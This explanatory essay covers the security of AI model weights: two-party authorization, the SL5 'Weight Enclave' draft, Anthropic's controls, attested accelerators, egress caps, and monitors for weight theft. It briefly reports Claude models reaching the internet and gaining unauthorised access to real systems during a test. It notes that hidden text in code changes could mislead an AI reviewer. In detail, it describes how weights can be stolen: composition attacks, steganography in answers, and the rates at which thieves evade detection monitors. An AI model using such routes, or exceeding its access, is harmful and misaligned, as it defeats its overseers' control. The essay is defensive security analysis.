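When training ends, someone chooses a checkpoint to put into service. People do this rarely and deliberately, so it is a good point to require two-party authorization, in which two authorized people must approve a sensitive action. One engineer names the checkpoint and the servers it should go to, and a colleague checks both and approves.

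The inference server then has to prove to the key server what hardware it has and what software it has started. If the proof is valid, the key server releases the data key, and the inference server decrypts the weights into memory, where they remain readable. An engineer who opens an interactive session on that machine (a command line where she types instructions and sees the results) could copy the weights to a file if her privileges are broad enough. A strict lab therefore allows no interactive sessions. When a server malfunctions, the engineer works from the error reports it sends out, changes the code, submits the change for review and signing, and deploys it again. This is very slow during an overnight outage, which is also when a lab is most likely to make an exception.

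Each machine also logs which build started, which server requested which key, and who approved the transfer. The entries have to go straight to a system that the engineers on these servers can't edit, or a thief could delete the evidence. A theft may be complete before anyone reads the log, but logs deter employees and may reveal an attacker who is still looking for a way in.

### Two people, one key

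A lab can enforce two-party authorization with an approval workflow or with cryptography, and Thiergart and colleagues accept either in their draft standard for SL5. In a workflow, software holds a request until another authorized person confirms it. The workflow is only as trustworthy as the people who administer the software, since someone who can edit the list of approvers may be able to add another account they control.

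The cryptographic method, called split knowledge, leaves no one person with the whole key. To split a key K between two custodians, the lab generates a random string R of the same length. It gives R to one custodian and K XOR R to the other, where XOR compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. XORing the two shares cancels R and leaves K. Either share alone is a random string that is equally consistent with every possible key, so its holder learns nothing about K, however much computing power she has.

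If either custodian loses a share, the lab loses the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids this. To let any two of three custodians recover the key K, the lab treats K as a number, picks a random number a, and gives custodian i (for i = 1, 2, 3) the value K + a·i, doing the arithmetic modulo a prime larger than K. Plotted against i, the three values lie on a straight line whose height at zero is K, so any two custodians can work out the line and find K. A single point doesn't narrow K down at all, because for each possible K exactly one slope gives a line through that point.

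Both schemes still require the key shares to be combined somewhere before anyone can use the key. If this happens on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer gets the whole key, so the shares should be combined only inside a hardware security module.

Thiergart and colleagues require that at least one of the two people who authorise an operation on the weights be a custodian with the draft's highest clearance. They consider the rule especially important because private companies can't vet staff as thoroughly as governments can. If an attacker has a one-in-a-hundred chance of corrupting any given custodian, the chance of corrupting two particular custodians is one in ten thousand only if the two chances are independent. They aren't independent if the custodians sit together, trust each other and receive the same phishing emails. NIST, whose catalogue of security controls supplies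 the underlying requirement, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, but rotation doesn't stop people from approving requests without reading them.

Two-party authorization also covers only requests made by people. Inference servers reload the weights whenever they restart, and a lab with thousands of servers can't have two custodians approve every reload. An engineer who can change the inference program doesn't need her own permission to read the weights, because the program already has it. The reviewer who approves changes to that program is therefore in effect the second party, and a careless review is as dangerous as carelessly approving a person's request for the weights.

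### Inside the weight enclave

Thiergart and colleagues combine these controls in a "Weight Enclave". Their draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI labs. An unofficially hosted copy of the web edition (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is still numbered 0.1 but lists an update dated 4 June. The draft adds requirements to NIST's catalogue and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It applies to "covered models", which are those that pass capability thresholds the lab sets for itself.

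The enclave is an isolated segment of the air-gapped SL5 Network, which exists only inside hardened rooms called Red Zones. Training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations) happen in the enclave because they need direct access to the weights. Everything else, including lower-risk models, stays outside. A researcher at a Red Zone terminal sends a prompt into the enclave through an internal API, and only the answer comes back.

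The enclave blocks every program that is not on an approved list, and a program is added to the list only after it has been tested and cryptographically signed. The draft also bans interactive coding environments. This will be hardest on interpretability researchers, who often revise their code in response to each result and rerun it dozens of times in an afternoon. In an enclave, every revision would have to be tested and signed before it could run. Researchers could instead develop their methods on a lower-risk model outside the enclave and bring in only the finished program, which works as long as the two models behave alike.

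The broader SL5 Network has looser rules to keep research quick. Code can run there without full human review if it is confined to a physical or virtual machine with few privileges. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind automated AI research, in which covered models write and run their own experiments. The weights stay inside the enclave, where the model answers queries, and the code it writes runs elsewhere. This separation is sensible because confinement can fail for mundane reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, reached the internet through a misconfigured third-party environment and gained unauthorised access to real systems. After a similar mistake on the SL5 Network, the model's code would still have no internet connection or direct access to weights.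 Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, as a form of insider threat, but they postpone measures aimed specifically at such models to a later revision.

Each enclave has to fit in one physical facility. A lab may build several but cannot connect them directly by network, because a link fast enough to move the weights between sites is also fast enough for an attacker to steal them. Anything too large for the enclave's limit on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted physical media. These rules may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The sites would have to exchange gradients, the adjustments to the weights that each one computes, and ordinary training does this after every step, often within seconds. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could instead exchange gradients once a day by carrying drives between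 them. They ask for better ideas, and for evidence on whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in series.

The physical requirements are also stricter than for the rest of the network. Racks that process covered models need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, over frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The shielding is meant to stop spies from reading a machine's emissions and to stop an advanced model from varying them to signal to the outside. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone need hardened, alarmed conduits even if the traffic is encrypted. The draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and these options differ enormously in cost.

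### A protected model has no customers

NIST's catalogue requires organisations to put publicly accessible systems on separate subnetworks. Thiergart and colleagues mark this requirement as not applicable because the SL5 Network has no such systems and no external connections. A customer's API request comes from the internet, so it can't reach a model on that network. A better gateway wouldn't help, because any gateway would be an external connection.

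To sell a covered model, then, a lab would have to put a copy of the weights on another network that customers can reach. That copy would have weaker protection, so a thief who couldn't get into the enclave would target it instead. The enclave would still protect the lab's newer models and unfinished checkpoints, but it would add little security for the model on sale. The lab could instead keep the covered model to itself and sell a smaller one trained on the covered model's answers. But the draft lists outputs among the assets that need protection, because a rival could use them to imitate the model. The lab would therefore have to decide how much of the covered model's ability to release through the smaller one.

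The draft accepts this drawback because it is written for a lab close to fully automated AI research. It predicts that a frontier model's value at that stage will come more from research inside the lab than from customers. A lab that pays for its computing with API revenue may disagree. Each lab also decides for itself when a model becomes "covered", and has a financial reason to set the threshold high or apply it late. A plausible compromise is to keep a new model in the enclave for some months, then move it to a commercial network once competitors have something similar and a theft would do less damage.

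### Anthropic's controls in May 2025

Among the documents discussed here, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the fullest account of weight security at a working lab. It describes measures that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced with Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own standard and doesn't correspond to RAND's SL3. ASL-3 requires strong protection against most attackers who try to steal the weights. Anthropic applied it as a precaution, without having established that Opus 4 needed it.

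The standard covers hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programs that target Anthropic specifically and roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can devise new attacks using undiscovered flaws. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights.

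Anthropic says it added more than 100 controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get another person's authorization at the time of the request, and the permission then expires automatically. These employees are by definition sophisticated insiders, so the standard does not promise protection from them. The control still helps against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account, which is the benefit Anthropic emphasises.

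Anthropic blocks any program on employees' devices that isn't on an approved list, a practice called allowlisting. The company claims only that this, together with software that watches devices for attacks, stops less sophisticated malware. The SL5 draft applies a similar rule to the servers that hold the weights, where there are fewer programs and any exception is more dangerous. Anthropic requires signed changes, and sometimes extra reviewers, for code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure, and it makes specific teams responsible for critical parts. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves engineers' time but gives attackers a reason to hide text in code changes to mislead Claude.

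The company also reports centralised security logs, automatic alerts, and honeypots, which are decoy systems with no legitimate users, so any access to them is suspicious. It considered its early limits on the rate of outgoing data the most unusual of its measures. It also said it still had to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls. These matter because a two-party rule with a standing exception for one team gives no protection against that team.

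| | Anthropic's ASL-3 controls, May 2025 | SL5 draft, version 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest attackers in scope | Criminal groups, corporate espionage teams, employees without access to weight systems | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |
| Network | No general air gap for weights; early limits on outgoing data | Air-gapped, with a separate enclave for weights |
| A person's access to weights | Security key, stated reason, another person's approval, time limit | Two people's approval, one of them a weight custodian |
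| Code | Signed changes, extra review for some; allowlist on company devices | Only tested and signed programs in the enclave, no interactive coding |
| Sale of the model | Through the API and cloud partners | Not from the same network |
| Evidence | The company's account, with some outside audits | Requirements on paper |

### What Anthropic has said in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. In version 3.4 (2026), effective 8 July, the company says it will "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It may replace individual measures, as long as the new ones are at least as robust.

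For more dangerous abilities, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Only the industry recommendations include security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". They apply it to models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, and to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally, because careful developers that stopped to build defences could fall behind careless ones and lose their influence. For models that automate research, Anthropic plans ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from people and models.

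The argument about competition makes some sense for a decision to pause, but much less for weight security. A lab that protects its weights better than its rivals do makes theft less likely even if none of them follow, though the extra security costs money and slows research. By Anthropic's own analysis, the most capable models need roughly SL4, and the company has not promised to provide it.

The policy also requires Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes the dangers of its models and its defences. The February 2026 report lists weight security and filters against misuse among the mitigations for ASL-3 models. Anthropic's separate risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which covers the danger that the model might act harmfully on its own, also has a section on weight security. The August 2026 report covers February to July and runs to 186 pages, according to a security blogger's commentary,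 rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report describes an incident in which contractors improperly obtained an API key. Anthropic found that nobody had taken model weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### What a key server can verify before it releases a key

Nearly all these controls leave the weights exposed on the inference server. AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run models, sit inside an ordinary computer, called the host, which has its own CPU (central processor), operating system and administrators. The host normally loads the weights and can read them. Confidential computing is meant to let the accelerator use the weights while the host can read only encrypted data.

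When the inference server asks for the data key, the key server first demands attestation from the accelerator, much as a lab might from a laptop. Handing over a key safely takes some additions to that exchange:

1. The accelerator's signed statement covers its protective settings as well as its firmware, and carries a fresh public encryption key. The accelerator signs with an identity key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
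2. The key server checks the signature and the firmware, and confirms that the protective settings are on.
3. If every check succeeds, the key server encrypts the data key with the public key from the statement, so that only this accelerator can decrypt it.
4. The accelerator blocks the host from part of its memory and only then decrypts the weights there. It encrypts its results before it lets the host see them.

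The public key in the statement prevents a relay attack. Without it, an attacker could forward the key server's request to a genuine accelerator, return the accelerator's response, and receive the data key on a different machine. Thiergart and colleagues specify the order of operations in the last step because even a brief overlap would expose readable weights to the host.

A frontier model is usually spread across many accelerators. The draft therefore requires them to authenticate one another without relying on the host and to encrypt all data sent over the cables between them. It also requires them to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if an attacker fully controls the host, because anyone who could change the firmware could turn off all the other protections.

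A valid statement from a server, like one from a laptop, doesn't rule out flaws in the approved software, and an approved inference program could still leak the weights. The lab signs that program, so confidential computing protects the weights from the host's owner and administrators much more than from the lab's own engineers. It does make key custody stricter, because the key goes to a measured machine instead of a person. But anyone who can edit the list of approved fingerprints can get a malicious machine approved, so changes to that list need approval from two people as much as requests for the weights do.

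### Where today's accelerators fall short

Thiergart and colleagues judge that current commercial accelerators don't meet the requirements in their draft. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment in the CPU, a protected area that the rest of the computer is not supposed to be able to read. An attacker who breaks into that area may therefore defeat the accelerator's protection without finding a flaw in the accelerator itself. Thiergart and colleagues call for a chip that controls its own memory and that the host cannot overrule. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the CPU from the parts that the owner has to trust, but labs can't order it in large quantities.

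Commercial chip makers also don't promise that their products will resist physical attacks. Weights must be unencrypted while the chip multiplies them, so an attacker who has the machine could open the chip's package and probe the circuits or memory. The draft requires tamper protection wherever readable data exists, possibly including a mechanism that erases the data when sensors detect an intrusion. It would also have labs test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, to check that isolation and attestation work as the maker claims.

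A subtler problem is what the draft calls composition attacks, in which an attacker combines permitted operations to get a forbidden result. Suppose a signed program takes a list of numbers x from the host, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, and returns Wx. A reviewer would see nothing wrong with this, because models perform this multiplication constantly. But if the host sends a list with a 1 in first place and zeros everywhere else, the program returns the first column of W. By moving the 1 along one place at a time, the attacker can get every column. In normal use the host never sees Wx, because later operations turn it into text, but a compromised host might see it if it could call each operation separately and in any order.

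Ascend-CC counters this with firmware that checks whether operations arrive in an approved sequence. The draft also suggests combining many operations into one program, a "fused kernel", that reveals only its final result. The lab would first verify that the program doesn't leak. Labs could use fused kernels without waiting for a chipmaker, but they make the software harder to write and change. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either method would work for training, fine-tuning and interpretability, where the programs vary much more than in inference. They also list the supply of suitable chips as an open question. Chipmakers have to include these features before they send a design to the factory, so a lab that wants them by 2028 or 2029 has to ask years ahead.

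### Weights in someone else's data centre

These limits matter most when the lab doesn't own the data centre. Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to large technology companies, some of which develop competing models. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised, under ASL-3, high protection against corporate espionage teams. While that version was in force, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the discussion forum LessWrong, argued on the forum that Anthropic's use of these data centres broke the promise. He wrote that an espionage team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft would have nearly unlimited physical access to machines holding Claude's weights if a senior executive at the company supported it, so Anthropic couldn't be highly protected against such a team.

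Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and has made no exceptions. He wouldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights, even with executive backing. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the policy's 14 May 2025 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

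Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He thought a definition of insider threats by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, supported counting the cloud companies' people as insiders. He also doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such theft. He said that at the current level of capability he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and that security that stops opportunistic attackers was enough to keep them from getting the models.

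Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people at Anthropic. He estimated that on Karnofsky's reading the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, instead of the 50 to 100 that readers would expect. He agreed that a theft by a cloud company was unlikely. He guessed that there was a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies has a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Another participant objected that a theft would be a felony and would ruin the company that tried it. Habryka cited Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a case in which executives had taken such a risk for less. He had no data for his percentages, but his argument about the policy doesn't depend on them, because the policy named classes of attacker without allowing for their motivation.

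Habryka has the better case on the wording. In the standard, as reprinted in Anthropic's ASL-3 report, the footnote defining basic and sophisticated insiders is attached to the words "internal employees". The report covers partners separately and says they must have equivalent controls, including their own insider threat protections. Karnofsky later added that he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights, and didn't know why the policy said "systems that process model weights". If his understanding is right, the exclusion doesn't cover data-centre staff and executives without that authorisation, so Anthropic has to be able to stop them. He guessed that they would find it quite difficult to get the weights out.

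That guess may well be correct for a technician acting alone, who would have to get past access approvals, logs and colleagues. It is much less convincing for an operation ordered by the cloud company itself, which appoints the colleagues and keeps many of the logs. Attested accelerators, with a key server that the cloud company doesn't control, would help against both. But commercial confidential computing isn't designed to stop physical attacks by a company that has its own machines, its own engineers and plenty of time. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky gave technical details, and Habryka accepted that publishing them could help attackers. Without those details, outsiders can judge what the policy promised but not what a data-centre employee could do.

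Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version. In version 3.4, the recommendation for models that could help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons refers to individuals, small teams and "opportunistic theft", which is close to the threat he described. The recommendation for models that automate research goes further, saying that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not count as threats to each other's weights. If such a regime existed and the cloud companies joined it, the scenario Habryka raised would be out of scope by design.

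### What outside auditors have checked

Anthropic's ASL-3 report lists the results of its outside audits. They include a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which assesses whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months, and CSA STAR Level 2, a certification for cloud services. Anthropic is also certified to two international standards, ISO 27001 for managing information security and ISO 42001 for managing AI. OpenAI and Google also hold SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates for products they sell to businesses.

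Such audits are good evidence that a company has procedures and follows them. An auditor might sample access requests and confirm that each has an approval on record. The auditor normally works within a scope the company has defined and doesn't try to steal anything. A company can therefore hold all four certificates and still have a server from which one engineer could copy the weights.

Anthropic also reports that third-party audits of its initial ASL-3 design led to important suggestions for improvement. The audits examined the design of the controls, and Anthropic names neither the auditors nor the weaknesses they found. The ASL-3 standard required only plans for auditing the security program. According to Anthropic's list of policy changes, since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, can request an external review of a Risk Report and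 must approve the choice of reviewers. A reviewer can find weak arguments by reading a report, but would need access to the servers to find a problem such as a forgotten administrator account.

A direct test would be to give an outside team one engineer's laptop and credentials, place a worthless file of the same size next to the weights under the same controls, and see whether the team could get it out. Anthropic says that penetration testers regularly simulate attacks on its systems to look for weaknesses that could expose the weights. Its ASL-3 report doesn't say how far any of these attacks got.

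## How much protection does a limit on outgoing data give?

An intruder who gets past the approvals and the signed code still has to move the weights out of the data centre. An egress limit slows that step by capping how much data can leave a protected environment in a given time. This helps protect weights because a frontier model takes up terabytes, while a typical answer to a customer takes up a few kilobytes. It wouldn't protect something as small as a password. Prompts don't count against the cap because they travel inward. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that roughly 20 times as much data goes in as comes out, based on about 20 AI safety researchers' use of APIs and coding agents.

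### How long a theft would take

The time a theft takes, in days, is

t = S / (f × B)

where S is the size of the stolen copy, B is the daily cap, and f is the share of the cap that the thief can use unnoticed. The forum post assumes a 1 TB model and a lab that sends out 1 TB of text a day, so the cap can't be lower than 1 TB. The lab can lengthen the theft by compressing its answers and lowering the cap to match, and the thief can shorten it by settling for a smaller, slightly worse copy of the model.

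| Situation | S | B | f | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief fills the whole cap | 1 TB | 1 TB a day | 100% | 1 day |
| Thief has to stay within 1% of the cap | 1 TB | 1 TB a day | 1% | 100 days |
| Lab also compresses its answers tenfold | 1 TB | 0.1 TB a day | 1% | 1,000 days |
| Thief also accepts a copy a quarter of the size | 0.25 TB | 0.1 TB a day | 1% | 250 days |

Both 1 TB figures are rough. For the daily text, the post starts with the roughly one trillion tokens a day that pass through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. It counts half of them as output, at 2 bytes each, and guesses that OpenAI produces four times as much. Those inputs give 4 TB, but the post gets 1 TB because of a multiplication error. A commenter used Google's token counts and Elon Musk's statements about the size of xAI's Grok models to estimate 1 to 10 TB of output per data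 centre per day and models of 1 to 10 TB. Within those ranges, a thief who used the whole cap would need between a tenth of a day and ten days to steal a model.

The value of f matters just as much and is harder to know. At f = 1, no customer would get an answer all day, and the lab would surely notice. But the cap has to leave room for busy hours, so some capacity is usually spare. If ordinary traffic averages 60% of the cap, a thief can use the other 40% without delaying any answers and finish in two and a half days. The lab can make this harder by allowing short bursts while capping the daily total, or by having someone investigate when the link is full at an hour when traffic is normally low.

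### From a forum post to a hardware cap

Ryan Greenblatt (2024) set out the argument in detail in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, noting that the basic idea was already circulating. A lab that spent far more on running its best model than on training it would do better to train a stronger one, so the two costs should stay roughly comparable. Greenblatt concluded that the total output of a lab's best model over its working life would probably exceed the model's size by no more than a few orders of magnitude, and that compression might close the gap.

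The post's example is a hypothetical GPT-6 that writes a short book for every person on earth, or about 800 trillion tokens in total. If each token compresses to 0.1 bits, the books take up 10 TB, while Greenblatt guesses that the model takes up 100 TB. A thief who used every outgoing bit while the model was in use would get only a tenth of it.

Both assumptions were generous. The model size came from multiplying an estimated 1 TB for GPT-4 by ten for each generation, but the commenter's range for 2026 stops at 10 TB. In an experiment accompanying the post, Fabien Roger used an even smaller model to help compress a small model's answers to below 1 bit per token, but he thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books take up 100 TB, ten times the size of a 10 TB model. Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break in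 physically, and about 60% that they would at least be a useful line of defence. According to the post, cheaper models, which labs design for high-volume use, generate far more text relative to their size and would be harder to protect this way.

A year later, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as part of its ASL-3 protections. When its systems detect unusual use of bandwidth, they can block the suspicious traffic. This works only if the system recognises the theft, so a thief who stays under the threshold can carry on. Anthropic said it expected to reach, over time, rates so low that a thief could hardly finish before being detected. Its full report adds that the controls are a step towards air-gapped networks, should those become necessary. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its controls make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect,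 but it did not give a rate.

Thiergart and colleagues call for a hard cap on outgoing data in their SL5 draft. Hardware at the edge of the weight enclave would limit the flow even if nobody had noticed an attack, and the lab would set the limit based on the size of the model and the attackers it expects. The cap doesn't have to distinguish a thief's traffic from a customer's, so a thief gains nothing by imitating customers. The device is also simple, so it is easier to inspect than a monitoring program. But the cap only sets a minimum time for the theft. If it allows 1% of a model out each day, a thief nobody notices can take the whole model in 100 days. The draft therefore adds monitoring and traffic analysis, with the cap still limiting the flow if those fail.

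### Making the answers smaller

Greenblatt's compression scheme uses two data centres. The inner one holds the strong model, and the outer one communicates with customers. Both have a copy of a weaker model that the lab could accept losing.

1. The outer centre receives a prompt, gives it a number and passes it inward.
2. The strong model writes an answer.
3. The inner centre uses the weaker model to work out how predictable each token of the answer is, and encodes predictable tokens in fewer bits.
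4. The encoded answer crosses the capped link, and the outer centre decodes it with its own copy of the weaker model.

The encoding method, arithmetic coding, uses about −log₂(p) bits for a token to which the weaker model gave probability p. A token with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of 99% takes about 0.015 bits. The better the weaker model predicts the strong model's output, the lower the lab can set the cap.

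Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how far this can go. For real conversations between users and chatbots, they trained small add-ons, each specialised in one subject, for the open model Mistral-7B. Choosing the add-on from the prompt alone worked nearly as well as choosing it after seeing the answer. They also had the strong model rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before they encoded it. The last column of the table applies their ratios to the 1 TB example, assuming the thief uses the whole cap.

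| Method | Size compared with the original | Time to steal 1 TB at the lower cap |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, an ordinary compression program | 0.33 | 3 days |
| Arithmetic coding with Mistral-7B | 0.18 | 5 to 6 days |
| The same with specialised add-ons | 0.09 | 11 days |
| Brief rewriting, then arithmetic coding | about 0.03 | about 30 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 250 days or more, if it always worked |

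The ratios depend heavily on the text. The ratios for rewriting come from mathematics and programming problems, which may suit rewriting better than requests for short stories do. A customer who pays for the strong model's exact words may also object to a paraphrase.

The last method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model attempts a problem and generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The strong model answers them, and the small model revises its solution. The questions don't have to cross the link, because the inner centre can run the same small model to generate the same questions. Only ten bits leave the centre, one per answer, instead of the roughly 18,000 in a typical answer to a competition mathematics problem.

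This method recovered 23% to 72% of the problems that the small model got wrong and the strong one got right on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems. Rinberg and colleagues also ran a control in which the small model answered its own questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, the control recovered 19%, against 23% with the strong model's help, and on algebra it did slightly better than the method itself. Much of the improvement therefore came from giving the small model another chance to check its work. The forum post, which presents the same research, says the method isn't ready for production.

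Thiergart and colleagues suggest simpler ways to reduce the data leaving their enclave, such as processing outputs before they cross the boundary. A lab could remove thinking tokens, the working that a model writes before its final answer. If a model writes 9,500 tokens of working for a 500-token answer, removing the working cuts the outgoing text by 95%. Programs inside the enclave could also summarize an experiment's results and send out only the summary, or the protected model could write a plan for weaker models to carry out on the wider network.

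### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Compression gives much less protection against a thief who hides the weights in normal-looking text, a technique called steganography. At many points in an answer, two or more words would work equally well. A thief who controls the inference server can have it pick one word to send a 0 and another to send a 1, and an accomplice who receives the answers can decode them.

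At 2 bytes per token, 1 TB of text is 500 billion tokens, so a thief who uses 1% of the cap hides about 0.16 bits per token. Lossless compression preserves the text exactly, including the hidden data. If the lab compresses its answers tenfold and lowers the cap to match, the hidden data takes up 10% of the new cap, and the theft still takes 100 days. The 1,000-day figure in the first table therefore holds only if some other measure keeps f at 1%.

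The accomplice also has to collect all this text. At 0.16 bits per token, sending 1 TB of weights takes 50 trillion tokens of answers. Buying them would cost $250 million at half a cent per thousand tokens, which is about what RAND estimated for computing power in 2024. A thief who can read other customers' answers doesn't have to buy them.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that removes most of a thief's freedom to choose the words in an answer. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and draws one at random. The draw depends on a starting number called the seed, so anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can repeat it. The gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated server with a trusted copy of the model then re-runs a random sample of these records, and the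 security team investigates any large differences from the logged answers. The server can check all the tokens of an answer in parallel, which is much faster than generating the answer again.

Uncompromised servers sometimes produce different tokens from the same seed. Processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding and can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. The thief has to hide the stolen data within these differences. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the check left less than 0.5% of the channel usable, so by the formula, stealing 1 TB would take more than 200 days.

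Rinberg and colleagues describe this as a slowdown of over 200 times, compared with a thief who fills the entire channel. They note that good steganography can hide nearly as many bits as the text would contain after perfect compression, and compression results suggest that this is at most about a tenth of its raw size. The slowdown is therefore closer to 20 times for a thief who was already hiding data in normal-looking answers. The paper also gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, 10⁻² in its abstract and 10⁻² percent in its list of contributions, so the number of false alarms to investigate could differ by a factor of 100.

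The bound holds only if the verification server and the logs are sound, the thief can't predict which answers will be checked, and no data leaves by another route, such as the timing of messages. A thief who can tamper with the logs can make a doctored answer look genuine. The tests used models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, while the largest commercial models have trillions.

The 2025 paper left open how to combine weak evidence from many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses that problem. Between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one token that didn't match, depending on the model, so an alarm triggered by any mismatch would go off constantly. The paper's monitor counts a mismatch more heavily when the winning token had a clear lead, because rounding rarely causes such a mismatch. Keri Warr,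 a co-author of all three research papers on compression and verification described here, works at Anthropic.

The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by

1 + λ × (A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how much to stake on the next answer, based only on earlier ones. Honest traffic gives the score no tendency to grow. The monitor runs seven versions of this test, each with a different threshold for a clear lead, and sounds the alarm when their average reaches 200. Allowing for errors in estimating q, the chance that honest traffic ever sets it off is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. The guarantee lapses if the prompts, the model or the serving software change, so a lab would have to recalibrate after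 every update.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two kinds of thief on four open models. The weaker one couldn't see the seed and hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, close to the rate in the 1% example. The monitor caught this thief every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. The stronger thief knew the seed and changed a token only when the top two were nearly tied. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught this thief at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it failed to catch the thief within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. If a thief could keep up that 0.030 rate across all the text in the forum example, stealing 1 TB would take about 17 months, and stealing a quarter-size copy would take a little over four months. The monitor raised no false alarms, but the tests used resampled recordings, not live traffic.

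For comparison, they turned the 2025 rule into a hard alarm that goes off at the first token the rule classes as dangerous. The alarm missed the weaker thief completely and flagged nearly every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed using the rule that way, but the result shows why a lab can't simply attach an alarm to a per-token test.

### Where the size advantage disappears

A lab with more customers needs a higher cap. If it serves them from ten data centres, each with its own copy of the model and its own 1 TB daily cap, it can send out 10 TB a day in total. A thief who controlled all ten could copy a different tenth of the model from each and finish in under two and a half hours at f = 1. Greenblatt suggests regularly shuffling the order of the model's neurons, which doesn't change its answers but stops pieces copied at different times from fitting together. The thief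 could sort the neurons into a standard order before copying them, but this takes more work and may be easier to spot.

Employees also need to move data out of the data centre. A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that a researcher might want to download server logs, or the results of thousands of test prompts, to analyse on a workstation. Greenblatt suggested putting the researchers' computers next to the data centre and capping the data that leaves the combined site. Training across several sites is harder to fit under a cap, because each exchange of gradients involves about as many numbers as the model has weights.

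Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap relies on protected models being "substantially larger" than the outputs that have to leave. If they aren't, the lab needs "alternative controls", which the draft doesn't specify. The assumption is more plausible in their enclave than at a commercial API, because the enclave has no outside customers. If 1,000 researchers each received 10 million tokens a day, the total would be only 20 GB a day, and stealing a 1 TB model within that limit would take at least 50 days. Thousands of AI agents running experiments around the clock could use up that margin quickly.

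The thief can also shrink S by compressing the weights. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (Brown and Mazeika) reports compression of up to 16 times with little loss of quality. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines the same threat. A thief can compress a model more than usual because it doesn't have to run quickly until the file is unpacked. Compression of 16 times would cut the 1,000 days in the first table to about 63, so a lab that sets its cap by the size of its own file will overestimate how much time it has.

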